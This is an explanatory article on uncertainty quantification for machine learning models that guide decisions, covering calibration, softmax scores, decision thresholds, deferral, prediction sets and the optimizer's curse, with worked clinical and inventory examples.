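# Uncertainty in machine learning models that guide decisions: why trusting a bare estimate causes harm

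## What a model's estimate says and what it leaves out

A machine learning model is a program that derives its rules from examples. For a new case, it returns an estimate, such as a diagnosis, a price, tomorrow's highest temperature, or the answer to a question. People or other programs act on these estimates, some of which are wrong. Researchers in uncertainty quantification try to add to each estimate a statement of how wrong it may be.

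Suppose a hospital screens patients with a model that prints "disease" when it puts the probability above one half and "no disease" otherwise. If the model gives one patient a 2% probability and another 40%, the doctor sees "no disease" for both. If she saw the probabilities, she might well send the first patient home and order another test for the second. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives a similar example of two eye scans, with 0.1% and 30% risk. Neither scan counts as likely diseased, but a doctor would probably make different decisions about them.

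This raises the questions of how people come to trust estimates that carry no reliable statement of uncertainty, and when they need to know that uncertainty as well as the best guess to make a decision. They don't always need it. For example, if a doctor would order the same test whether the estimate was 2% or 40%, the difference doesn't affect the decision to order it.

*Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018) called for systems that judge each inference by how much relevant training data lies behind it, and that report the uncertainty and its source to the person making the decision. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) argued that users should see a model's uncertainty alongside explanations of its behaviour, but noted that research on how uncertainty estimates affect users had only just begun.

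### Point estimates and predictive distributions

"No disease" is a point estimate, a single best guess (a label, a number or an answer) that doesn't state how wrong it may be. The estimate often comes from a predictive distribution, the probabilities the model assigns to every possible outcome. For the two patients, these are 2% against 98% and 40% against 60%. When the outcome is a number, the distribution is a curve over all possible values, which people usually summarize as a mean and error bars. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a forecast of 943 crimes in a city, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 10.

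One can also report how spread out the probabilities are without reporting which outcome is most likely. A common measure of this spread is entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible outcomes. With two outcomes, it ranges from zero bits, when one is certain, to one bit, when both are equally likely. The patient at 2% has an entropy of 0.14 bits and the patient at 40% has 0.97. Entropy is enough for a system that only has to decide whether to call a doctor, but the doctor needs more information because 40% and 60% have the same entropy.

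### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome itself, so more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge and could be reduced with more or better data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the meaning of a Swahili word. Tossing a fair coin ten thousand more times would not make the next toss any easier to predict. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may also give even odds that "kichwa" means head or tail, but they can remove that uncertainty by looking the word up in a dictionary.

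A predictive distribution does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. A coin known to be fair has a 1/2 probability of heads. So does a coin whose bias is unknown, if every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, because the possible biases average to 1/2. The predictions differ only once data arrive. After ten tosses that all land heads, the prediction is still 1/2 for the fair coin but 11/12 for the unknown one. Our patient at 40% could be in either position. She may resemble thousands of earlier patients, four in ten of whom had the disease, or she may resemble nobody in the training data. Kaplan and colleagues want a system to separate these situations. A case between two well-documented groups should get about 50% for each, with little uncertainty about that figure, while a case far from all the data should get little belief in either answer and high uncertainty.

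The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on which inputs the model has. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of cases that overlap on one measurement but separate completely once a second is added. The apparent randomness came from the missing measurement. A more reliable clinical test can likewise reduce seemingly irreducible uncertainty in a diagnosis.

Some uncertainty comes from missing knowledge but cannot be reduced by collecting more of the same data. Young (2026) proves this with a simple construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Cases fall into two regions. All the training data comes from the first, where labels are fair coin flips. The model has to predict a label in the second, where every label equals one hidden bit. The training data contains no information about that bit, so the uncertainty stays at one full bit however much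 training data is added, even though none of it is due to chance. A single labelled case from the second region removes it. A clinical model trained only on adults' records may be in roughly this position when it is used for children.

Researchers disagree about what "epistemic" uncertainty should measure. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a model that has narrowed the probability of an outcome to either 0 or 1 without settling which. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining candidates, but close to its minimum if it means the number of candidates left. They also cite experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice both captured much the same thing. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes to stop organising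 uncertainty into these two types and instead derive measures of it from the decision at hand and its losses.

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is still useful to someone who has to act, because it helps them ask whether more records of the same sort would help, whether a different test would, or whether nothing available would. Separate on-screen readings for each kind deserve much more suspicion.

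### Calibration, accuracy and ranking ability

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. Calibration is agreement between predicted probability and observed frequency. Of the cases a calibrated model puts at 80%, about 80% come true. A model is overconfident when its predicted probability of being right is higher than the rate at which it is right. Ranking ability is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the scores' absolute size. Researchers measure it by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

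A model's confidence can be well calibrated without separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and vice versa. If one patient in ten has a disease, a model that assigns every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated, and its answer of "no disease" is right nine times in ten. But every answer carries the same 90% confidence, so the confidence can't show which answers are wrong, and the AUROC is 0.5. A second model might attach 99% confidence to each of its 60 right answers and 98% to each of its 40 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, but its confidence averages 98.6% when only 60% of its answers are right. A user with access to its track record could catch every error by rejecting answers with less than 99% confidence, whereas a user who trusted the stated confidence would catch none.

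The Brier score puts a price on such mistakes. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0, and lower is better. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, attaches 80% to every answer and gets 60 right. Each right answer contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the score is (60 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.28. Had the model attached 60% to the very same answers, the score would have been (60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.24. In general, for a stated probability p and an observed frequency q,

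$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The last term is the penalty for miscalibration, here 0.2² = 0.04. It is zero only when p equals q, so overstating confidence always worsens the average score. A flat 50% on every answer would have scored 0.25, better than the model did at 80%, even though 60 of its answers were right.

With those same 60 right answers, a model can score below 0.24 only if its confidence tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. If it stated 90% confidence on fifty answers and got 45 right, and 30% on the other fifty and got 15 right, its Brier score would fall to 0.15 and its AUROC would be about 0.81. Expected calibration error, another common measure, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are sorted into bins by stated confidence, with each bin weighted by its size. It is 0.20 for the model at 80%, and zero for the useless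 one that puts every patient at 10%.

All of these are averages over a set of cases, but a doctor treats one patient at a time. If a model makes 100 diagnoses at 80% confidence and 80 are right, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But if 50 of the patients are old and the model is right about 48 of them, it is right about only 32 of the 50 young patients, so its accuracy for them is 64%. Bhatt and colleagues describe how this could happen with breast cancer, where older patients may dominate the training data because the disease is more common among them.

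### When the cases change

A calibration check only shows that a model is well calibrated on cases like the ones tested. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car whose training data come from San Francisco but which has to drive through a Boston winter. Engineers who expect snow can prepare for it, but nobody can list every such change beforehand. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) write in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a model will usually work much worse when deployment conditions change. Its stated confidence may not fall along with its accuracy. A classifier of medical images that was well calibrated on one hospital's scanner may be poorly calibrated on another's, and the doctor there can't tell from the percentages, which look the same as before.

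### Why a raw score is not yet a probability

Many people who meet a percentage in a model's output assume that somebody checked it against results. Often nobody did. Classifiers built on neural networks commonly end in a step that researchers call softmax. The network computes one number zᵢ for each class, on no fixed scale, and softmax turns these numbers into shares:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

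The shares look like probabilities because they are positive and add up to one, but the formula doesn't include how often the network is right. Rudner and Toner concede in a note that training penalises confident mistakes on the training data to some extent. Its aim is accurate output, though, and there is no particular reason why a score of 99.9% should mean a better chance of being right than a score of 95%.

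The formula also has no option for "none of the above". Rudner and Toner imagine a model that reads handwritten zip codes and is given a page with a bug splattered across it. The model must still assign the ten digits probabilities that add up to 100%.

The scores can even change for reasons unrelated to the content of the input. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) reports a classifier whose top score for one photograph was 0.92. Multiplying the photograph's pixel values by 0.7 lowered the score to 0.88, and multiplying them by 1.3 raised it to 0.97. This follows from the formula. With two classes whose numbers differ by 2, the leading class gets 88%. If both numbers are multiplied by 1.3, they differ by 2.6, and the same class leads with 93%.

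The scores are still useful. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that they separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 84%, even on a dataset where much of the training material itself received justifiably low scores. A raw score can therefore have some ability to rank cases even when it is poorly calibrated, and it is sensible to use it only for sorting cases until someone has compared it with outcomes. Language models add a complication because they score wordings. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but the probability is divided between them, so a low score for one phrasing need not mean a low score for the fact.

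### Warranted trust and overreliance

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines a person as trusting a model when she believes it can keep a particular commitment and accepts the risk that it may not. Her trust is warranted if the model's actual reliability causes it. The paper proposes testing this by making the model better or worse and seeing whether her trust changes. In the paper's example, trust based on a polished interface fails this test. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the interface is some evidence of the model's quality, but trust based on it would remain even if the model became unreliable. Such trust is unwarranted even when the model happens to be good and nobody gets hurt.

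Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct requires the user to have the patterns that distinguish the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. A user who knows which recognisable groups of cases a model tends to get right can rely on it in those cases and ignore it in others, even if it is right only half the time on a two-way choice. Jacovi and colleagues note that calibrated probabilities can supply these patterns, which a bare label cannot do.

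Overreliance is following a model's output when it is wrong and one's own judgement or a check would have done better. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a common measure of it, agreement with the model, includes people who had reached the same answer by themselves. Researchers also disagree about how to define appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes up a definition in which it is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Under this definition, a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system is merely complying. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) objects that the current definition lacks statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions. It separates how often a person follows the model from how well that person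 can tell the cases apart.

Suppose a doctor is right about 80 patients in 100, and a model that gives only labels is right about 95. If nothing on the screen or in her own examination helps her identify the model's five errors, her best policy is to follow it every time, and she will repeat all five. Telling her to be more sceptical would only make her less accurate. If the model also gave a certainty score, and the five errors were among the ten least certain cases, she could re-examine those ten patients and leave the other ninety alone.

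## What a decision needs besides the best guess

Whether the doctor should re-examine those ten patients depends on how burdensome a second examination would be and how bad a missed illness would be. Decision theory is the branch of mathematics that combines the consequences of each choice with their probabilities. Simeone (2026) uses it in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* to work out what someone needs to know to act well in an uncertain situation.

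### From an observation to an action

Simeone builds a decision from four parts. The state is the fact that matters but that the decision maker can't see, such as whether a patient is ill. The observation is what she can see, such as a scan. The action is what she chooses to do, and the utility is a number for how well each action turns out in each state. If p(s|o) is the probability of state s given observation o, and u(s, a) is the utility of action a in state s, then the average utility of an action is

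$$U(a \mid o) = \sum_s p(s \mid o)\, u(s, a),$$

and the best action is the one with the highest average.

Unless beds or drugs are short, the doctor can solve this for each scan separately, because what she does for one patient doesn't change the result for another. The scan enters the formula only through the probabilities, so once she has them, she no longer needs the scan to choose an action. She generally can't keep only the most likely state, because the less likely ones also affect which action is best, and more may be at stake in them.

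Suppose that treating a healthy patient has a loss of 10, leaving an ill one untreated has a loss of 90, and the two right decisions have a loss of zero. (Losses are utilities with the sign reversed, so the doctor wants the lowest average.) If the risk of illness is p, the average loss is 10(1 − p) for treating and 90p for not treating. The two are equal at p = 10%, and above that she should treat. For a patient at 30%, the average loss is 7 with treatment and 27 without it, so she should treat even though the best guess, "healthy", is right seven times in ten.

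The threshold for treating someone depends only on the ratio of H, the harm of treating a healthy person, to B, the benefit of treating an ill one, each compared with not treating. It equals H/(H + B). Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, derive it for the general case in which all four combinations of action and state have a utility. They quote utilities for colorectal cancer of −100 for a missed cancer, −11 for a detected one, −1 for an unnecessary examination and 0 for a healthy person left alone. That makes B = 89 and H = 1, so the threshold is 1/90, or about 1.1%. A label that changes to "cancer" only at 50% would be of little use for that decision.

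One can also work out the relative harm of the two errors from the threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. Her threshold is 10%, so she counts a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The threshold may be lower for a younger man with school-age children and higher for a man who dislikes invasive procedures. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* reports a heart model's results at thresholds from 5%, where one missed patient counts as much as 19 unnecessary referrals, to 30%, where one missed patient counts as much as about two.

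People have to supply these costs, often as rough guesses. If a missed illness cost 40 instead of 90, our doctor's threshold would be 20%. Bontempi (2023), in *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making*, argues that researchers have worked too much on probabilities and too little on costs. He added random errors of equal size to both in a two-action problem like the doctor's and measured how much worse the decisions became. Errors in the costs often did more damage, and in some settings they led to three times the lowest achievable loss. But the comparison depends on how "equal size" is defined. His main calculation used costs of 0.3 and 0.5, so an error of 0.1 is a third of one cost and a fifth of the other, which isn't obviously equal to an error of ten percentage points in a probability.

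### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose the model gives a patient a 2% chance of being ill when 15% of patients like her are ill. The doctor expects an average cost of 1.8 from not treating and 9.8 from treating, so he sends the patient home. The true average cost is 13.5 for not treating such patients and 8.5 for treating them, so his choice adds 5 per patient. He has no reason to hesitate, because the model's estimate makes not treating look much better.

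An error of the same size in the other direction would do no harm, because she would treat the patient whether the model gave 28% or 15%. The harm depends on whether the error moves the estimate across the threshold, and how far beyond the threshold the true risk lies.

Good ranking doesn't prevent this. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by ten. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a man at 40% risk now hears that his risk is 4% and declines the biopsy. With our doctor's costs, not treating a patient like him would cost 36 on average, compared with 6 for treating him.

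A doctor who suspects that her model is miscalibrated might lower her treatment threshold to be safe. Rothblum and Yona propose choosing the threshold that minimises worst-case regret, which is the most she could lose compared with the best threshold in hindsight, given a limit on how far off the probabilities may be. We can apply the idea to a single patient with a predicted risk of 8%, when the usual threshold is 10%. If the prediction may be off by 5 points, the true risk lies between 3% and 13%. She could lose 3 by not treating (if the risk is 13%) and 7 by treating (if it is 3%), so she shouldn't treat. If the prediction may be off by 15 points, the true risk lies between 0% and 23%, since it can't be negative. She could now lose 13 by not treating and only 10 by treating, so she should treat. Extra caution makes sense here only when the possible error is large compared with the threshold.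 This fits Rothblum and Yona's result that the best threshold moves only when the harms of the two kinds of error are unequal enough. They also tested the method on predictions of complications after brain injury, and found realistic conditions in which the more cautious threshold led to better decisions.

### Passing a case to someone else

The doctor may also be able to ask a specialist. Suppose the specialist is always right and charges 5. Not treating has an expected cost of 90p, which is below 5 when the risk is below about 5.6%. Treating has an expected cost of 10(1 − p), which is below 5 when the risk is above 50%. Between 5.6% and 50%, the doctor should defer to the specialist. For the patient at 30%, deferring costs 5, while treating has an expected cost of 7. Deferring saves the most at 10%, where treating and not treating both have an expected cost of 9, so a specialist who charged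 more than 9 would never be worth asking.

Chow (1957) studied this problem for machines that read printed characters, and gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. The rule now named after him usually takes a simpler form, in which every error has a penalty of 1 and every rejection has a penalty of c. With two classes, the rule rejects a case when the probability of the first class lies between c and 1 − c, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. If c is 0.2, the rule accepts the first class at any probability above 80%, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Our doctor's range isn't symmetrical around one half because one of her two errors is worse than the other.

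A less reliable specialist is worth asking less often. If she missed one ill patient in ten, the average loss from asking her would be 5 + 9p, and the doctor should defer to her only when the probability of illness, p, is between about 6% and 26%. The doctor should then treat the patient whose probability is 30% without asking her.

Deferral doesn't help a patient whose predicted risk is 2% when it should be 15%. Her prediction is below the 5.6% threshold, so she is sent home without seeing the specialist, even though the expected loss is 13.5 for sending her home and only 5 for asking the specialist. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows more generally that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class.

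The doctor can choose whether to treat without knowing if a risk of 30% comes from chance or from ignorance, but knowing this would help her decide whether to order a test. Simeone shows that someone who is unsure which model is right, and who wants the best average result, should average the models' probabilities and put the result into the same formula. Suppose half of the patients who look like this one have a risk of 0% and the other half a risk of 60%. Treating all of them costs 7 on average, the same as if each had a risk of 30%. A test that reveals which half a patient belongs to would reduce the average cost to 2, because the doctor would leave the first half untreated at no cost and treat the second half at a cost of 4. The test would have no value if every patient had a risk of 30%.

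### When the best guess is enough

Some decisions need only a point estimate. Suppose someone has to choose a number a, and the cost is the square of its distance from the outcome Y. If Y has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average cost is

$$\mathbb{E}[(a - Y)^2] = (a - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The second term is the same whatever she chooses, so she should choose the mean and doesn't need to know σ. The mean is also enough when utility rises in proportion to the outcome. If a shopkeeper earns 2 on every unit sold and can restock at any time, her average earnings are twice the mean demand, so she needs only the mean to decide whether they cover the rent.

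She needs even less if no plausible outcome would change her decision. If the shop breaks even at 40 units and demand will almost certainly lie between 60 and 140, she should open it whether the best guess is 80 or 120.

A bare label can be enough too, if its cut-off matches the decision. A model that prints "treat" when the true probability is above 10% and "don't treat" when it is below gives our doctor all she needs to choose between them. It doesn't help a colleague whose threshold is 20%, and it doesn't tell the first doctor when to call the specialist. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, make a similar point about rain forecasts, which people use to decide whether to take an umbrella, move a party indoors or turn off the sprinklers. These decisions have different costs, so a forecaster who publishes the probability lets people apply their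 own thresholds, instead of choosing one for everyone by publishing only "rain" or "no rain".

Suppose the shopkeeper can't restock and has to order before she knows the demand. Each unit she is short costs her 9, and each unit left over costs her 1. An extra unit saves her 9 if it sells and costs her 1 if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering as long as its chance of selling is above 10%. She should therefore order enough to have a 90% chance of meeting all the demand. If demand follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), this is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With a forecast of 100, she should order about 106 units if the standard deviation is 5 and about 126 if it is 20.

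| Standard deviation | Best order | Average cost of best order | Average cost of ordering 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 106 | 9 | 20 |
| 20 | 126 | 35 | 80 |

In both cases, ordering the best guess costs more than twice as much as necessary. If shortage and surplus cost the same, she should order 100 units whatever the standard deviation.

### What calibration buys

The calculations so far assume that we know the patient's true probability, but nobody does. Simeone proves that a calibrated model is still enough for a useful guarantee, as do Gopalan and Hu.

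Take all the patients to whom the model gives the same probability, say 30%. If the model is calibrated, 30% of them are ill. Now apply any one action to the whole group. Its average utility is 0.3 times its utility for an ill patient plus 0.7 times its utility for a healthy one, which is exactly what the doctor calculates from the model's output before she acts. In symbols, if the model's output is the distribution q, then

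$$\mathbb{E}[u(s, a) \mid \text{output } q] = \sum_s q(s)\, u(s, a).$$

She expects treating 1,000 such patients to cost 7,000. Apart from random variation, the actual cost matches this, because about 700 of the patients are healthy and treating each of those costs 10.

The action with the best predicted average is therefore also the best single action for the group. A rule that uses only the model's output can't distinguish between members of the group, so it has to give them all the same action or pick actions at random, which only mixes the best average with worse ones. The same argument applies to every other group, so no such rule can do better overall.

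Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse. If acting on a model's probabilities as though they were correct is the best policy for every possible decision, the model must be calibrated. They also bound the loss from trusting a miscalibrated model. When utilities run from 0 to 1, the loss is at most twice the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency. It can be that large if a model gives every case 50% and the true frequency is slightly higher, because a decision with its threshold between the two is wrong in every case. If the predictions are spread evenly and each is too high by a small amount ε, the loss is only about ε². For any given threshold, few cases lie close enough for the error to change the decision, and those cases lose little. With a gap of 5 percentage points, the loss is 0.1 in the first example and about 0.0025 in the second.

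Full calibration is hard to achieve when there are many possible outcomes, because the whole list of probabilities has to be right. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, note that the data needed to achieve it without harming accuracy grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. They study a weaker condition, decision calibration, which requires the probabilities to be right on average among the cases that lead to the same action. Suppose our doctor treats two equally large groups with predicted rates of 20% and 40%, but true rates of 5% and 55%. The average is 30% either way, so the average loss from treatment is 7 per patient, as predicted. If she knew about the error, she would do better to leave the first group untreated. Kiyani and colleagues prove that acting on the model's probabilities gives the best worst-case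 result for someone who knows only that the model is decision-calibrated.

The guarantee is of little use when a calibrated model gives every patient the same risk. If 20% of patients are ill and the model gives everyone 20%, the doctor treats everybody at an average cost of 8, which she could have done without a model. A second calibrated model gives half the patients 2% and the other half 38%. She now treats only the second half, and her average cost falls to 4. The guarantee holds for both models because she makes the best use of the output she has in each case. The proof compares her only with people who see the same output, so someone who can also examine the patient may do better.

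### Guarantees instead of averages

Some decision makers care more about avoiding a bad result in the case at hand than about the average result. They can use value at risk, a measure from finance, which at a 5% risk level is the highest utility that an action has at least a 95% chance of reaching. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that for someone who wants to maximise this guaranteed utility, the right form of uncertainty is a prediction set, a set of possible outcomes built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. The decision maker finds each action's worst result within the set and takes the action whose worst result is best.

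Simeone gives a short proof for a single observation. Let C be a set that contains the true state with a probability of at least 95%, and let v be the worst utility within C of the action that the rule selects. Whenever the true state is in C, the action's utility is at least v, so a utility of at least v is guaranteed with a probability of at least 95%.

A decision maker can get as good a guarantee from a suitable prediction set as from the full probabilities. One such set consists of all the states in which the action with the highest value at risk, v, gives at least v. By the definition of value at risk, this set contains the true state with a probability of at least 95%. The action's worst result within the set is at least v, so the worst-case rule offers the best possible guarantee with this set. Which sets are suitable depends on the utilities, so a set built for one decision may be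 a poor choice for another.

For the patient with a 30% chance of being ill, a 95% set must contain both "ill" and "healthy". The worst possible loss is 90 without treatment and 10 with it, so the doctor treats. For a patient at 7%, the set must still contain both states, so she treats again, although not treating would have a lower average loss (6.3 against 9.3). At 4%, a set containing only "healthy" is large enough, since it has a 96% chance of being right. Not treating a healthy patient causes no loss, so she sends the patient home.

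As that last case shows, value at risk limits how often things go badly but doesn't account for how badly they go. The doctor would make the same choice even if a missed illness cost 9,000. If she accepted a 20% failure rate, she would leave a patient at 15% untreated, although she should treat that patient under the average-cost rule. When severity matters, Simeone recommends conditional value at risk, which is the average result over the worst cases. For the patient at 4%, the worst 5% of cases are the 4% in which the patient is ill and another 1% in which the patient is healthy. Over those cases, not treating costs 72 on average and treating would cost at most 10, so the doctor should treat by this measure.

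Kiyani and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee 95% coverage for each patient from a finite sample without further assumptions. Their method guarantees it on average over patients, so coverage may be higher for some groups and lower for others.

A test of the method used chest X-rays that showed normal lungs, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. A neural network estimated the probability of each, and the possible actions were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing. A rule that maximised average utility assigned no action to over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. The worst-case rule, set to a 2% failure rate, assigned no action to less than 10% of them, and its average utility was less than 5% lower.

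This result depends heavily on the utilities. In the paper's table, no action scores 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while further testing scores 4 and 8 respectively. With only these two possibilities, testing has the higher average score only when the probability of COVID-19 is above 43%. A rule that maximises the average will therefore recommend no action for many infected patients, because the table sets a fairly small penalty for missing them. Someone who finds that unacceptable could either switch to the worst-case rule or give missed infections a lower score and keep maximising the average. The experiment doesn't show which is better. The worst-case rule has a clearer advantage when people can agree on a tolerable failure rate but not on how to score a failure.

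A decision maker can also guard against having too little data. Simeone considers every distribution close enough to the observed frequencies and chooses the action whose worst average loss across them is smallest. Suppose 2% of the patients in the doctor's records were ill. With 100 records, his general formula allows a true risk of up to about 17% at 95% confidence. The average loss could then be as high as 15 without treatment but at most 10 with it, so a cautious doctor treats. With 1,000 records, the limit falls to about 7% and the average loss without treatment is at most 6, so she sends the patient home. The formula is loose, and a sharper one would require fewer records, but the same best guess of 2% can still lead a cautious doctor to different actions depending on how many records she has.

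### What has to be measured

These proofs cannot show that a particular model is calibrated. They assume that 30% of the patients given a 30% chance of being ill are ill, and only records of what happened to such patients can confirm that. Even with records, a full check is impractical with more than a few outcomes because, as Simeone explains, it requires grouping cases by the model's entire list of probabilities. People usually check only the probability of the top answer, and the result depends on how they choose the bins. The coverage guarantee for prediction sets also assumes that new patients resemble the ones whose records set the coverage. A hospital with different patients has to measure both calibration and coverage again.

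## Why the option with the best estimate tends to disappoint

Decision theory recommends the action with the highest average utility, but people can only compare estimates of that average, and the estimates contain errors. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should therefore expect some disappointment, even if each estimate on its own is unbiased.

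### How unbiased estimates give a biased winner

Smith and Winkler imagine three options that are all worth 0. An analyst estimates the value of each one, with independent errors that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. If she picks the option with the highest estimate, her average disappointment is 0.85, because that option is still worth 0. With 10 such options the highest estimate averages about 1.54, and with 100 it averages about 2.51, even though each estimate is as accurate as before.

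In general, if V̂ᵢ is the estimate for option i,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat V_i\big] \ge \max_i \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_i\big].$$

When the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side is the true value of the best option, and the left-hand side is the average of the highest estimate. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) applies the same inequality to decisions tuned on past data, which tend to perform better on those data than on new data.

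The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. The table shows this for three options whose true values are evenly spaced, with the gap between neighbours measured in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

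These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1 because of a simulation error. With the corrected figure, an analyst who picks the best option almost three times in four still overestimates the value of her choice by about half a standard deviation.

A 2026 blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the analyst is still choosing well. If all her estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest one is her best bet, even though that estimate is too high. But an inflated estimate can lead to a bad decision later. Suppose that changing suppliers costs a shopkeeper 0.5, and that three new suppliers are just as good as her present one. If she changes whenever the highest of her three estimates is a gain of more than 0.5, she will change about two times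 in three and lose 0.5 each time.

### Shrinking each estimate by its own error

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what one knows about options of that kind. Suppose the true values of such options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and that the error of an estimate x has standard deviation σ. Among options with that estimate, the average true value is

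$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid x] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, x.$$

The larger the error, the more the estimate shrinks towards 0, the average of all the options.

If τ and σ are both 1, the analyst should halve every estimate. With three options, her highest raw estimate averages 1.20, and the option behind it is worth half that, 0.60, on average. With 100 options, the averages are 3.55 and 1.77. A longer list therefore leads to a better option on average, but also to more disappointment for someone who trusts the raw estimates. Halving every estimate doesn't change the ranking, so the analyst picks the same option but expects less from it.

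Shrinking can change the ranking when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose again that τ = 1, and that one option has an estimate of 2.5 with an error of 2, while another has an estimate of 2.0 with an error of 0.5. The first estimate shrinks to 2.5/5 = 0.5 and the second to 2.0/1.25 = 1.6. Someone who picks the option with the higher raw estimate gets, on average, less than a third of what the other would give.

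She needs to know each option's error separately to see this. If she knew only the model's overall error, she would have to shrink both estimates by the same factor. Using the average of the two squared errors, she would shrink them to 0.80 and 0.64 and still pick the wrong option.

The correction also depends on τ, which the analyst has to supply. In this example the second option remains the better choice unless τ is above about 3.8, so she could be quite wrong about the spread of the true values and still choose well. The promised value is more sensitive to τ than the choice is. With τ = 0.5, the second option is worth 1.0 on average instead of 1.6. If she has many estimates, she can estimate τ from them. For example, if a hundred estimates have a variance of 2 and their errors have a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1.

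Machine learning models tend to make their largest errors on cases that are rare in the training data, so those cases appear too often among the highest estimates. A company that bids for houses based on a model's valuations, as Zillow did, will tend to buy houses that the model overvalues.

One can also check the chosen option on new data. In the three-option example, a second, independent estimate of the chosen option averages 0, which is correct. But Iyengar and colleagues point out that records kept for checking can't be used for choosing. Cross-validation reduces this loss by repeating the split with a different portion held back each time. With only a few portions, it makes decisions look worse than they are, and using one portion per record requires solving the whole problem again for every record. Iyengar and colleagues derive a formula that estimates the optimistic bias and removes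 it after solving the problem only once. They tested it on a 40-asset portfolio chosen from 100 observations. The uncorrected average understated the portfolio's risk and five-part cross-validation overstated it, while the formula was accurate enough to identify the best level of caution. Unlike splitting the data, the formula requires some mathematical knowledge of the problem.

### Judging a plan by the model that chose it

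Checking on new data is harder when the data show the result of only one action per person. Agencies that resettle refugees choose a town for each family. Their records show whether a refugee found work in that town, but not whether she would have found it elsewhere. Someone who proposes a new allocation therefore has to estimate the missing outcomes. A common method is to train a model on the records, find the allocation with the highest predicted employment, and report that prediction as the benefit.

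In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) argue that nobody should evaluate a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each case) this way. Their name for the problem, "winner's curse", comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. They collected 55 papers published in *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024 that estimate a model, optimise a decision with it and report a gain. Of these, 53 relied on a model to fill in the missing outcomes. Among those 53 papers, 35 used exactly the same model to choose the policy and to judge it, and only nine gave a confidence interval for the gain.

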